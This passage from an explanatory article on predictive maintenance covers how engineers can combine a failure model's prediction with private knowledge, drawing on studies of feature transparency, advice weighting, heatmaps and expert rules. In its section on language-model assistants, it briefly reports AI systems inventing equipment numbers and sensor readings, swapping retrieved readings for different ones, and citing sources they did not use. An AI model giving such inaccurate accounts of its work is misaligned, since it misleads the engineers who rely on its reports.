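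A model may have used an input even if that input has a low attribution score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which the only relevant input gets a SHAP score of zero while irrelevant ones get nonzero scores. These models are artificial and don't show how often this happens in practice.

Attribution is still useful for finding errors. If it traces most of the pump's extra predicted risk to oil temperature, the engineer should check that sensor first. Pashami and colleagues observe that research on explanations has mainly aimed to win users' trust or debug the model. Finding out what information the model lacks is a different task that starts with looking at the machine.

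### Facts that are commonly missing

In instrumentation.co.za's *Why AI will never truly understand machines* (2026), Annemie Willer, a manager at the condition-monitoring company WearCheck, gives examples of information that a model typically lacks. A technician may have felt some looseness but not logged it, or somebody may have topped up with the wrong grease, skipped the torque checks or run a fan uncoupled for three minutes at start-up. Willer claims that events like these cause most failures. She gives no figures, and her company sells diagnostic expertise, but her examples suggest where to look for gaps in the model's data.

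A missing fact can still affect the readings, so the engineer should also check whether the prediction partly reflects it:

| Often missing | How to check | Where it may already show |
|---|---|---|
| Recent repairs that nobody logged | Ask the last shift, and compare parts taken from the stores with the work orders | Readings taken since the repair |
| Installation faults | Check the alignment and bolt torque, and ask who fitted the part | Vibration, if it rose after the installation |
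| Smells and sounds | Ask the operators, and stand by the pump at start-up | Vibration, if the sensor samples at the right moment |
| Planned changes in load | Compare the production plan with the load in recent data | Nowhere, unless the plan is an input |
| Spare-part quality | Look up the supplier and batch, and ask how others from the batch have lasted | The fleet's failure rate, if the plant has used such parts for years |
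| Operator habits | Watch a start-up on each shift, and count starts and stops | This pump's past readings |

Logged facts need checking too, because maintenance logs contain errors. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (2025) tests software that accepts, rejects or corrects each log entry before a model uses it. A repair logged against the wrong pump would give the model incorrect repair histories for both that pump and the one actually repaired.

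### An input statement for the pump

The statement of what the model has taken into account should fit on a page. In an invented example for a pump, it might begin with these details: the model predicts any breakdown that stops the pump within 30 days; its training data come from 140 pumps of this type, running at 1,000 to 1,800 rpm; it uses the history of a repaired pump only up to the day of the repair; and its data for this pump end at midnight on Monday. An engineer reading it on Wednesday morning would know that the prediction doesn't reflect anything that has happened to the pump since then.

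| Subject | Already in the 20%: do not adjust | Not in the 20%: adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Oil temperature | The hot oil, as a daily average up to Monday | Heat that began after Monday |
| Vibration | The average level in steady running | Grinding at start-up, which the average excludes |
| Housing temperature | The warmth that usually comes with hot oil | Only the warmth beyond that |
| Oil condition | Whatever the temperature and vibration imply | Metal flakes, as far as the readings don't imply them |
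| Age and repairs | Running hours, and repairs logged by Monday | A bearing replaced on Tuesday |
| Other parts | The usual rate of seal and motor failures | A seal that is visibly leaking |
| Use | A load like that of recent months | Double load next week |

Most subjects appear in both columns, so a list of inputs alone is not enough. A sensor fault needs a corrected reading and a new prediction, as with the broken thermometer. The statement should also make clear that the 20% excludes contract penalties and other costs.

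The developer can fill in the middle column, and the software can fill in the dates. People who know the plant need to fill in the right-hand column, which can never be complete because nobody can list every unrecorded fact in advance. Somebody also has to revise the whole statement whenever the developer retrains the model.

### Assistants built on language models

A fixed statement of what the model has taken into account doesn't work for a maintenance assistant built on a language model. Many such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the plant's manuals and repair records for passages that match the question, and the language model writes an answer from those passages. Two questions about the same pump can therefore draw on different records.

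In *SuSi-RAG*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant in use on a Bosch production line. They tested it on 26 questions for which experts had verified the right source document. Their new search ranked that document first for 25 questions (96.2%), compared with 16 (61.5%) for an ordinary search. No search can find records that haven't been loaded, so a dashboard also lists "knowledge gaps", stations whose history is not yet in the system.

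The assistant gave 10,664 answers in eight months. Users flagged 529 of them, and experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, an error rate of 3.75%. Nobody checked the unflagged answers, so the true rate could be higher. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to flag, because an answer that leaves out a recent repair looks fine to a technician who hasn't heard about it.

A language model can also answer from its general training, without any plant documents. In *From Documents to Database* (2025), researchers asked a model where 12 types of equipment tend to fail. Supplying relevant documents raised the precision of its answers by up to 20 times. If an engineer can't see whether the search found anything, she can't tell whether the answer is based on plant documents or only on the model's general training.

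Some assistants also look up data themselves. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 140 maintenance questions for testing such systems. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, traced many of the failures, including invented equipment numbers, miscounted events and made-up sensor readings, to data access. When they had the language model write database queries instead of reading the documents, its success rate rose from 65% to 82–83%. They work for the company behind the database, so an independent test would be useful. Their system also labels facts that the language model supplied itself, which any assistant could usefully do.

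The assistant can find the right data and still use them incorrectly. *LOCA-bench* (2026) documents a case in which a system retrieved the correct readings for a factory machine, then wrote different ones into its code and reported a normal machine as abnormal.

Source links help the engineer check an answer, but they don't reliably show what the assistant used to write it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains that a model may write an answer from its general training and then add a plausible citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by copying four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. A small language model then cited the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on questions based on other web pages, although the original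 source was still available. Rates for maintenance records could be quite different, but a work order cited by the assistant may have had no influence on its advice.

An assistant may also receive a fact and fail to use it. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven language models on data from a simulated chemical plant, with and without the diagnosis of a specialised tool. The language models were right in 65% of cases alone and in 77% with the tool's diagnosis, while the tool alone was right in 83%. The language models missed the correction in 140 of the 295 cases where the tool could have corrected their mistake. If an assistant has the failure model's 20% estimate and advises that the pump is fine, the engineer should look at the estimate directly.

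A model's inputs are easier to list when conventional software calculates all the evidence and the language model only interprets it, as in the cutting-tool monitor described in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026). A developer can write a fixed input statement for that evidence, although Kim's results suggest that the language model may still neglect part of it.

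Other assistants need to include with every answer a list of the documents retrieved and their dates, the latest repair record loaded for the machine, and any claims that rest on the model's general training. The engineer can also test an assistant by asking about something she already knows. If she asks when the pump last had a new bearing and the answer leaves out yesterday's replacement, she should not assume that the assistant's advice on the pump takes the replacement into account.

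## Whether telling people the model's inputs improves their predictions

An input statement takes work to write and keep current, so a plant needs to know whether it improves people's predictions. In three demand forecasting experiments reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) found that participants who knew which inputs an algorithm considered made smaller errors. The explanation starts with the fact that people often average advice with their own estimate.

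### Why averaging fails

In a second example, a pump has the same costs as the first, and the model reports its remaining life. The model estimates 60 days from the sensor readings. The engineer interprets the same readings poorly and would estimate 30 days from them alone. But she also knows the pump is about to move to lighter duty, which will add 20 days, so her guess is 50.

The best estimate is 80 days, which adds the engineer's 20 days for the lighter duty to the model's 60 from the sensors. The model's estimate is too low because it doesn't account for the lighter duty, and the engineer's estimate of 50 is too low because she misread the sensors. Any weighted average of the two falls between 50 and 60. Her estimate makes the model's 60 look slightly too high, when her knowledge of the duty should raise it.

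A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Write *M* for the model's estimate, *e* for the engineer's error in reading the evidence that the model also uses, and *g* for the effect of what only she knows. Her own guess is then *M* + *e* + *g*. If she gives it a weight *w* and the model the rest, she ends up at

*M* + *w* × (*e* + *g*),

when the best estimate is *M* + *g*. The average includes a share *w* of her error and only the same share of her knowledge. Here *e* is −30 and *g* is +20, so she moves down from 60 when she should move up by 20.

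The opposite mistake occurs when she has no private information:

| | Lighter duty ahead | No change in duty |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 60 days | 60 days |
| Engineer's own guess | 50 days | 30 days |
| Equal average | 55 days | 45 days |
| Best estimate | 80 days | 60 days |

When the equipment's duty is about to get lighter, the engineer's estimate stays too close to the model's. When the duty isn't changing, she should accept the model's estimate of 60 days, but her estimate differs from it by 15 days.

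Choosing a better weight for her own guess helps only a little. Suppose that over many pumps her errors in reading the sensors are typically 30 days in either direction, her private facts typically change the correct figure by 20 days in either direction, and the two are unrelated. If she always accepts the model's figure, her typical error is 20 days. The best constant weight on her own guess is *g*² / (*e*² + *g*²) = 400 / 1,300 ≈ 0.31, which reduces the typical error to about 17 days. If she instead adjusted the model's figure only for her private facts, she would remove the error completely in this idealised case, where the model reads the sensors perfectly and she knows exactly how much the duty changes the figure.

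The difference can change the decision. Suppose the plant will overhaul the pump at a shutdown in 60 days whatever happens, and the pump's actual life has about a two-in-three chance of being between two-thirds of the estimate and one and a half times the estimate. The risk that the pump fails before the shutdown is then about 59% if the estimate is 55 days and about 24% if it is 80 days. The break-even risk is 30%, so an engineer who averages would spend 3,000 on a repair when waiting would cost about 2,400 on average.

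The figure of 80 assumes that lighter duty adds a fixed number of days, but it may instead lengthen the pump's life in proportion. If the engineer added 20 days because she expected a 30-day life to become two-thirds longer, the same reasoning raises the model's 60 days to 100. She needs to know which assumption she is making before she adjusts the model's figure, although both results are well above both guesses.

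### The feature-transparency experiments

Balakrishnan and colleagues hypothesised that people are prone to naive advice weighting, in which they keep the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information about the case. This would produce both mistakes in the table.

In Balakrishnan and colleagues' first experiment, online participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards naive advice weighting, which the researchers estimated increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

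*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, notes that people sometimes know valuable things that an algorithm can't access, yet their overrides frequently make its predictions worse. Naive weighting helps explain this old puzzle without assuming that people generally trust algorithms too little or too much. An engineer can trust the model to a moderate, sensible-looking degree on every pump and still misjudge how much to trust it on most of them, because the right amount depends on the pump.

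The second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling users which inputs a model uses, even if its inner workings stay hidden. Feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%. For the pump, the engineer would learn that the model uses the sensors but not the production plan. She could then drop her own reading of the sensors and keep her 20 days.

The algorithm could remain a black box throughout. This matters to a plant that buys its software, because a supplier can list the model's inputs without revealing how the model works.

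For the third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues designed an intervention to move people away from weighing advice at all. Participants were to use only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%. In the pump example, the engineer would stop asking how much she trusts the model's 60 days compared with her own 50. She would ask what she knows that the model doesn't, and how many days it is worth. (Researchers have also tried the answer to this question, the private information adjustment, as a way of *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*.)

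A 25% fall in error would cancel a 33% rise, and a 34% fall would cancel a 52% rise. By this rough estimate, either remedy could cancel the low end of the harm from naive weighting, but neither could cancel the high end. The percentages come from separate experiments, so the comparison is loose, and the gap between 25% and 34% doesn't cleanly measure what the training adds to the list.

Overconfidence may also explain part of the problem. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to an AI's predictions. It attributes this largely to people thinking their own information was more precise than it was. Listing the model's inputs may not correct this. An engineer who learns that the model already uses vibration may still believe that she reads vibration better than it does, and keep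 averaging her judgement with its prediction. The two explanations are compatible, since the weight people give their own judgement can be both constant and too high, but only constant weighting predicts that people will stay too close to the model when they know something important.

### When an input is on the list but out of range

A list of inputs can also mislead engineers into thinking that the model accounts for everything. For example, speed may be on the list, but the model is still extrapolating if the pump now runs faster than any in the training data.

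*Warnings and Endorsements* reports three online experiments on this situation. They tested a hypothesis closely related to naive advice weighting, that people adjust an AI's predictions by similar amounts whether or not a case resembles the training data. Ideally, people would adjust much more in unfamiliar cases. Participants who saw both familiar and unfamiliar cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the optimal prediction than participants who saw only one kind. Apparently, people could find a suitable adjustment when the same one worked for every case, but had trouble switching between two.

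When the software warned participants that a case had values outside the training range, their distance from the optimal prediction fell by an average of 35%. An endorsement, which was a message that the case was within the range, reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. The endorsement is a less obvious idea, and it might be as useful as the warning in a plant, because it helps the engineer see when to leave the model's prediction unchanged. The messages also helped in cases only marginally outside the range, where it is least clear how much an engineer should worry.

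The warning complements feature transparency. The list of inputs is the same for every pump until somebody retrains the model, but the warning depends on today's readings, so the software has to issue it.

### Simple models and explanations

Much of the earlier research on transparency examined how a model works, not what it leaves out. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models varied in how many inputs they used and whether participants could see how the model combined them. People shown a simple, visible model were better at anticipating its predictions but no better at correcting its mistakes. Understanding a calculation is evidently a different skill from noticing what it lacks, and the engineer needs the second skill when the production plan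 changes.

Their third experiment used a standard measure called weight of advice, which records how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice. If the engineer starts at 50 days, sees the model's estimate of 60 and settles on 55, her weight of advice is 0.5. The scale is meant to run from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it completely. The best answer for the pump, 80 days, has a weight of 3, which looks like a mistake or a typing error. Anyone who evaluates technicians by this measure alone would penalise the ones who used their private information correctly.

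Explanations of individual predictions have mixed effects. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. If those effects stayed the same regardless of how often the AI was right, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 2.5 points for an AI that is right 80% of the time and lower it by about 0.15 points for one that is right half the time.

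One would expect this pattern if explanations mainly persuade. A list of inputs is less persuasive because it contains no argument that the prediction is correct. That may be an advantage, although none of these experiments directly compared input lists with explanations.

Transparency also does not necessarily make people more willing to use an algorithm. Dargnies and colleagues studied hiring algorithms with 744 workers and 754 managers. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, transparency had surprisingly little effect on the workers' preferences, but giving managers feedback on their own hiring performance raised their delegation to the algorithm from 34% to 50%. A list of inputs is therefore unlikely to win over technicians who ignore the failure model altogether. It is meant for technicians who already look at the prediction and need to know what to do with it.

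### Heatmaps for factory inspectors

The experiment closest to a maintenance shop took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) recruited all 56 workers available on one shift. They excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved everything. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years of experience.

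Each worker judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Senoner and colleagues randomly assigned some workers to see only the scores. The others saw the same scores and a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marked where on the board the AI detected a possible fault.

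| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The heatmap raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 points, and they spent no more time on each image. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards the worker rejected.

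The last two rows need some care because the AI's own scores imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, with two missed defects and three false alarms. Workers with heatmaps therefore overruled about 4.8 wrong predictions each, and workers without them about 4.3. The difference was much larger for correct predictions, of which workers without heatmaps overruled about 13 each and workers with them about 3. So the heatmap's main effect was to reduce how often workers overruled the AI when it was right.

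That makes sense because a heatmap helps people check evidence they share with the AI. The worker and the AI look at the same image, so the worker seldom has information the AI lacks. If the AI marks a solder joint, the worker can look at that joint and see whether anything is wrong with it. A similar display for the pump could mark the part of the vibration spectrum behind a high risk estimate, but the engineer couldn't learn from it that the production plan is missing from the model.

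Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The radiologists again followed more of the correct predictions with heatmaps (82.1%, compared with 72.4% without them), but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8%, compared with 57.7%). This looks more like the result for the medical students, where explanations made people agree with the AI whether or not it was right. People are easier to persuade about a faint shadow on a lung than about whether a solder joint is missing, and many signs of machine wear are probably more like the shadow.

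The factory result comes from one shift in one plant, where 14% of the boards were defective, a higher share than inspectors normally see. One of the authors has since moved to EthonAI, a company that sells AI software to manufacturers. Still, the experiment used random assignment, real products and experienced workers, and most research on this subject lacks at least one of these.

### Choosing which inputs to show

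A model with three hundred inputs does not fit on a screen, so somebody has to decide which inputs to show. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) gives a theory of this choice, in which software sees all the facts of a case and shows a limited number of them to the user, who makes the decision.

The best choice of which facts to show depends on how the user interprets the missing ones. A naive user takes the facts shown at face value and guesses the rest. A sophisticated user also considers why the software picked those facts. If the screen usually shows whatever is abnormal and today shows nothing about the seal, she infers that the seal is fine.

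Suppose a pump has 100 independent yes-or-no checks, each abnormal in 10% of pumps, and the screen has room for five results. If the screen shows the same five checks every time, the squared error in the user's estimate of the pump's overall condition falls by 5%. If it shows up to five abnormal results, the formulas in Guo and Spiess give a reduction of roughly 45% for a naive user and 50% for a sophisticated one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing which results to show for each pump, and users don't need to be sophisticated to get it.

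Showing people more information can also make their predictions worse. In their smallest example, a machine has neither of two faults, only the first, or only the second, with equal probability. Suppose it has neither. If the screen shows nothing, a naive user gives each fault a one-third chance, for a total squared error of 2/9. If the screen shows only that the first fault is absent, she gives the second a 50% chance, and her error rises slightly to 1/4. The information is true and relevant, but it increases her error because it makes her think a fault that isn't there is more likely.

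Guo and Spiess also ran a simulation on survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. A method that chose up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss by more than half and did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. The users were simulated and followed the naive rule exactly. The method also used each home's actual value to choose the facts that would lead the user closest to it. Whether the pump will fail isn't known in advance, so maintenance software would have to choose facts using its own prediction, and any error in that prediction would affect which facts it showed.

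For a failure model, highlighting can support the list of inputs but shouldn't replace it. If the screen highlights only vibration, an engineer may conclude that the model ignored the hot oil and raise her risk estimate to account for it. She would then count the oil twice, since the model had already included it. Designers can avoid this by keeping the full list within reach and labelling the highlighted items as a selection.

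### Prompts about what the model cannot observe

Another approach is to prompt people to consider "unobservables", facts that may affect the outcome but are unavailable to the model. Holstein and colleagues (2023) tested such prompts in an online experiment, described in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. The prompts changed how people combined the model's output with those facts, but did not necessarily improve performance. Their effect varied with participants' prior knowledge of the subject.

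This is compatible with the 25% improvement from feature transparency, because making people think about a missing fact only gets them to adjust, and they can adjust by the wrong amount. A prompt such as "the model has no data on changes in duty" could lead an engineer to add 20 days, or 60, or to subtract some because the word "change" sounds worrying. She also wouldn't learn from it that she should stop adjusting for the sensors, which the model already uses. The full list of inputs shows her both what the model leaves out and what it already includes.

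A prompt can also suggest that the model lacks information that its inputs mostly cover. If the prompt mentions housing temperature, which is not a model input, the engineer may adjust for a hot housing even though the oil temperature, which is an input, already reflects most of that heat. The prompt should note this overlap in the same line.

### From online participants to technicians

None of the experiments on feature transparency used machine failures, and the demand forecasters did not have years of practice. How far the 25% figure applies to an experienced technician is therefore a matter of judgement.

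Expertise solves only part of the problem. An experienced technician reads the sensors better than a novice, which makes *e* smaller in the algebra above and reduces the harm when she has no private information. But suppose she reads the sensors perfectly, so her own guess for the second pump is 80 days. If she averages it equally with the model's 60, she gets 70, which reflects only half of what she knows about the duty. Experts have more private information than online participants do, so staying too close to the model may harm their predictions more.

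Professionals also appear to make related mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied radiologists with AI assistance in a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and, despite long training in reading images, did not account for the overlap between the two. There is no obvious reason to expect technicians to do better.

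Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with people recruited online, which allows a rare direct comparison between experts and laypeople. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points for the laypeople and 7.7 points for the factory workers. For this task, an online sample would have given a close but slightly low estimate of the effect on professionals. The comparison covers only heatmaps, though, and Holstein and colleagues found that expertise did change the effect of prompts about missing facts.

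Field experiments suggest that professionals do have information that algorithms lack. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes one by Kesavan and colleagues at a US chain of automotive spare-parts shops. Allowing people to adjust the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. Products with little historical data, where one would expect an algorithm to be weakest, were among those that benefited most. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied whether loan evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. The evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone whether or not the rationale was shown, so professionals can sometimes add value without being told how an algorithm reached its answer.

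Other differences between the laboratory and the plant make the benefit harder to predict. A demand forecaster finds out how much was sold, but an engineer who repairs a pump never learns how long it would have lasted without the repair, so she gets less practice at judging how large her adjustments should be. Nobody tells her that a noise at start-up should change her estimate by 12 days. Real inputs also overlap, as with the hot housing and the hot oil, so even with a complete list she has to judge how much of an observation is new to the model. These differences suggest treating the 25% figure as a sign that the list is worth having, not as a forecast of the improvement.

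A plant could run its own test cheaply by giving the list of inputs to some crews, chosen at random, and comparing all the crews' estimates of remaining life with what technicians later find inside the machines. The plant should randomize by crew rather than by pump, because an engineer who has read the list for one pump will remember it at the next.

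## Ways to combine the expert's judgement with the prediction

A list of the model's inputs helps the engineer see what to adjust for. The plant still has to decide when she sees the prediction, what question she answers, and whether she or the software combines her judgement with the prediction. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes three arrangements used in forecasting: experts adjust a computed forecast, someone merges two separate forecasts, or the experts' knowledge becomes an input to the model. A plant can also ask the engineer only for the adjustment, or use only the model's prediction for some machines.

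### Adjusting the prediction

In the simplest procedure, the engineer reads the 20% on the screen and raises or lowers it to account for what she knows that the input statement doesn't cover. Then she compares the result with the break-even risk of 30%. This takes a minute or two and needs no records.

*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, concludes that such adjustments can improve a computed forecast when they add important information. They tend to make it worse when they reflect information already in the forecast, or come from optimism or political interference. In a plant, the interference might come from a production manager who wants the pump to run until Friday's order is out. That deadline changes the cost of a stoppage, so it belongs in the break-even risk. An engineer who lowers the failure probability from 35% to 28% to avoid an argument hides the deadline's effect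 in a number that should reflect only how likely the pump is to fail.

People seem reasonably good at judging informal information. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a 1998 experiment in which business students forecast a series of figures using rumours about where it was heading. They made good use of correct rumours and quickly recognised incorrect ones. After an incorrect rumour they discounted the next correct one, but only for a short time. People may therefore give too little weight to a report from an operator who recently raised a false alarm.

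Deciding how far to move the figure is harder. People who see a number first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the metal flakes justify 50%, an engineer who starts from 20% may stop at 28% and leave the pump running. *Forecasting* reports that people adjusted better when they had a database of outcomes from similar past situations. Explaining the reasoning behind the forecast also helped when the underlying pattern was simple. Telling people only the latest outcome is unlikely to help, because a single outcome is mostly noise and people already pay too much attention to recent events. A list of what happened to the last twenty pumps with flakes in their oil would help the engineer more than hearing that last week's pump survived. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory studies.

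### Judging first

The plant can avoid anchoring by hiding the prediction until the engineer has examined the pump and written down her own estimate. She then sees the 20% prediction and may revise her estimate. A large gap between the two figures gives her a reason to look for a broken sensor or a fact that one estimate leaves out.

Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, describe an earlier experiment in which people estimated the risk that a defendant released before trial would reoffend or miss the court date. The experiment compared ways of presenting an algorithm's estimate, and people predicted most accurately when they made their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. But in 36% of cases the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those, or roughly one case in nine overall,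 the person made it worse after seeing the algorithm's figure.

The procedure gives the engineer two numbers but no rule for combining them, which can lead to naive advice weighting. In another experiment that *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reviews, participants made a forecast and could then revise it using a statistical forecast, temperature data or both. They gave the temperatures more weight when these were more predictive, but their weights were still not optimal. They also did not learn to rely more on the temperatures over time, so practice alone may not correct the weighting.

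Her first estimate may also stop being independent of the model's. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who never saw the algorithm's estimates gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, and they were more accurate than usual in those cases. The algorithm never gave zero. People who saw its estimate after every case almost stopped giving zero, even in the first estimates they made before seeing it. An engineer who has compared her estimates with the pump model's every morning for a year may also have learned to predict its output. If she and the model then both give 20%, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates. The plant could slow this down by sometimes not showing her the model's figure.

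Two judgements per machine take time, so the procedure suits a few expensive machines better than a large fleet.

### Stating only the private information adjustment

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking the engineer how far the model's prediction should move to account for what she knows and the model doesn't use. A formula then applies her answer, called the private information adjustment. This replaces the usual request for a direct forecast, such as how likely a pump is to fail within 30 days. They point out that her adjustment can improve the prediction even when people's own forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's.

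Suppose the engineer hears the grinding noise, and that among pumps with the same readings it is twice as common in those about to fail. To forecast the risk directly, she first has to interpret the oil temperature, vibration and running hours. On Monday she judges that these readings imply a risk of about 25%, and the noise raises her forecast to 40%. On another day she judges that the same readings imply 10%, and she forecasts 18%. If she is asked only for the adjustment, she says on both days that the noise doubles the odds. The software then doubles the model's odds from 0.25 to 0.5, which gives a risk of 33%, high enough to justify a repair. Her direct forecasts would have justified a repair only on Monday, although the pump was in the same condition on both days.

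The difference between the two questions comes from random error in how she reads the sensors. If she were always too pessimistic by the same amount, software with a record of her forecasts could learn that amount, subtract it and recover the effect of the noise, so the two questions would work equally well. When her error varies from day to day, the software can't tell whether a high forecast reflects the noise or an overly pessimistic reading of the sensors.

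The second pump, which the model predicts will last another 60 days, shows roughly how large this effect is. As before, suppose that the engineer's private facts typically change the correct figure by 20 days in either direction and that the model makes perfect use of the sensor data. Suppose also that her errors are unrelated and that the software gives each kind of answer the best possible weight. Ignoring her would leave a typical error of 20 days.

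| Her random error in reading the sensors | Her random error in judging private facts | Error left with her full forecast | Error left with her adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 9 days | 9 days |
| 10 days | 10 days | 12 days | 9 days |
| 30 days | 10 days | 17 days | 9 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 18 days | 17 days |

Ibrahim and colleagues prove the same pattern in a more general model. The adjustment's advantage grows as people make more random errors in using public information, meaning data the algorithm also uses. It shrinks as they make more random errors in using private information, which the algorithm lacks, and disappears if they are perfectly consistent. Their controlled experiments supported these predictions, but the participants were students and online workers, not engineers. The size of the gain in a plant would depend on how erratically its engineers read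 sensors.

The 34% fall in error in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* is related evidence because participants were supposed to deviate from the algorithm only to account for their private information. But they still set the final figure themselves, so the result doesn't show what a formula would add.

For the pump, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The screen shows the prediction and the input statement.
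2. The engineer names each fact that the prediction doesn't reflect. If there is none, she answers "no change" and moves on.
3. For each fact, she states a likelihood ratio, or a number of days if the model predicts remaining life.
4. The software applies the adjustment, scaled by how well earlier adjustments have matched the outcomes.

Percentage points would be a poor unit for adjusting risks. A grinding noise that doubles the odds of failure raises a 20% risk by 13 points, to about 33%, but raises a 5% risk only to about 10%. An engineer who had learned to add 13 points for grinding would overestimate the second risk at 18%.

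The scaling in the last step can change the decision. If past adjustments have been too strong, the software can raise each ratio to a power below 1. With a power of ½, the engineer's ratio of 2 becomes 1.4 and the pump's risk becomes 26%, which is too low for a repair. The plant needs a fair number of recorded outcomes to estimate the power, and until then it has to use her ratios unscaled.

The procedure depends on the engineer leaving out information that the prediction already reflects. If she includes the hot oil in her adjustment, the formula will count it twice. Double counting can also happen when two people report the same fact. If the night shift and the day shift each enter the grinding noise, the software will multiply the odds by 4 unless it records adjustments by fact instead of by person.

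### Writing expert rules into the model

With thousands of machines, nobody can adjust every prediction. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations*, Nikitin and Kaski (2022) had maintenance experts write rules that the software could apply to every machine, in this case office computers and servers. When an expert found a wrong prediction, the system prompted the expert for a rule that would have caught the error, such as one based on the number of memory and software alerts. The expert wrote the rule in ordinary language, and somebody translated it into code.

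A rule returns a number between 0 and 1. In their example, 1 means that somebody should examine the computer immediately and 0.5 means that there isn't enough information to tell. The software averages the rules, giving each one more weight for computers similar to the one that prompted it, and combines the result with the learned model:

score = α × model's prediction + (1 − α) × average of the rules,

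where α is the weight on the model.

Nikitin and Kaski tested this on 21 days of data from 1,075 computers at one company. They counted a computer as failing if it later produced an unusually high number of errors and warnings. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Predicting 48 hours ahead | Predicting about 120 hours ahead |
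|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| With 3 rules | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| With 5 rules | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| With 20 rules | 0.78 | 0.81 |

A few rules made almost no difference. With twenty rules and the longer period, the system found 77% of the failing computers instead of 69%, while the share of correct alarms fell from 87% to 84%. For every hundred failing computers, it found eight more and raised four or five more false alarms. If the pump's costs applied, where a missed failure costs 7,000 more than a planned repair, finding those eight would be worth the extra false alarms.

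In a simulation with artificial experts, rules raised the score from 0.34 to 0.57. The simulated model started from a much lower score, so the larger gain is weak evidence of what real experts would add. Nikitin and Kaski also checked live predictions with experts and customers on a few days and found that most of them led the experts to a real problem. They project from this that user complaints could fall by up to half in the long run, but they had no comparison group.

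The experts in this study added little private information. Their rules used alerts and measurements that the system already had, so they contributed a better interpretation of shared information. A pump expert could do the same with a rule for vibration that rises while the load falls. A rule for the grinding noise would not work until operators recorded the noise in consistent words. Bernardo gives an example from helicopter maintenance, where software has to convert "SWPLT", "SWPL" and "SWP" to "swashplate" before it can use the notes.

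Averaging can also change the estimated risk without any new information about the pump. Suppose that α is 0.8 and a single rule returns 0.5 because it can't determine whether the pump will fail. The pump's 20% becomes 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%. Nikitin and Kaski state that their score is not a calibrated probability and is meant for ranking machines. An engineer can use such a score to decide which pump to look at first, but she can't compare it with a break-even risk of 30% until somebody has checked how often pumps with that score fail.

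A rule that filled a gap in the model in March may be redundant by September because the model has learned the same thing, so the developer should set the weights again after each retraining. A rule from another site may not apply at all. For a new company, Nikitin and Kaski start with rules from the companies whose data look most similar and test whether these improve predictions on the new company's own history.

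### Retraining on engineers' corrections

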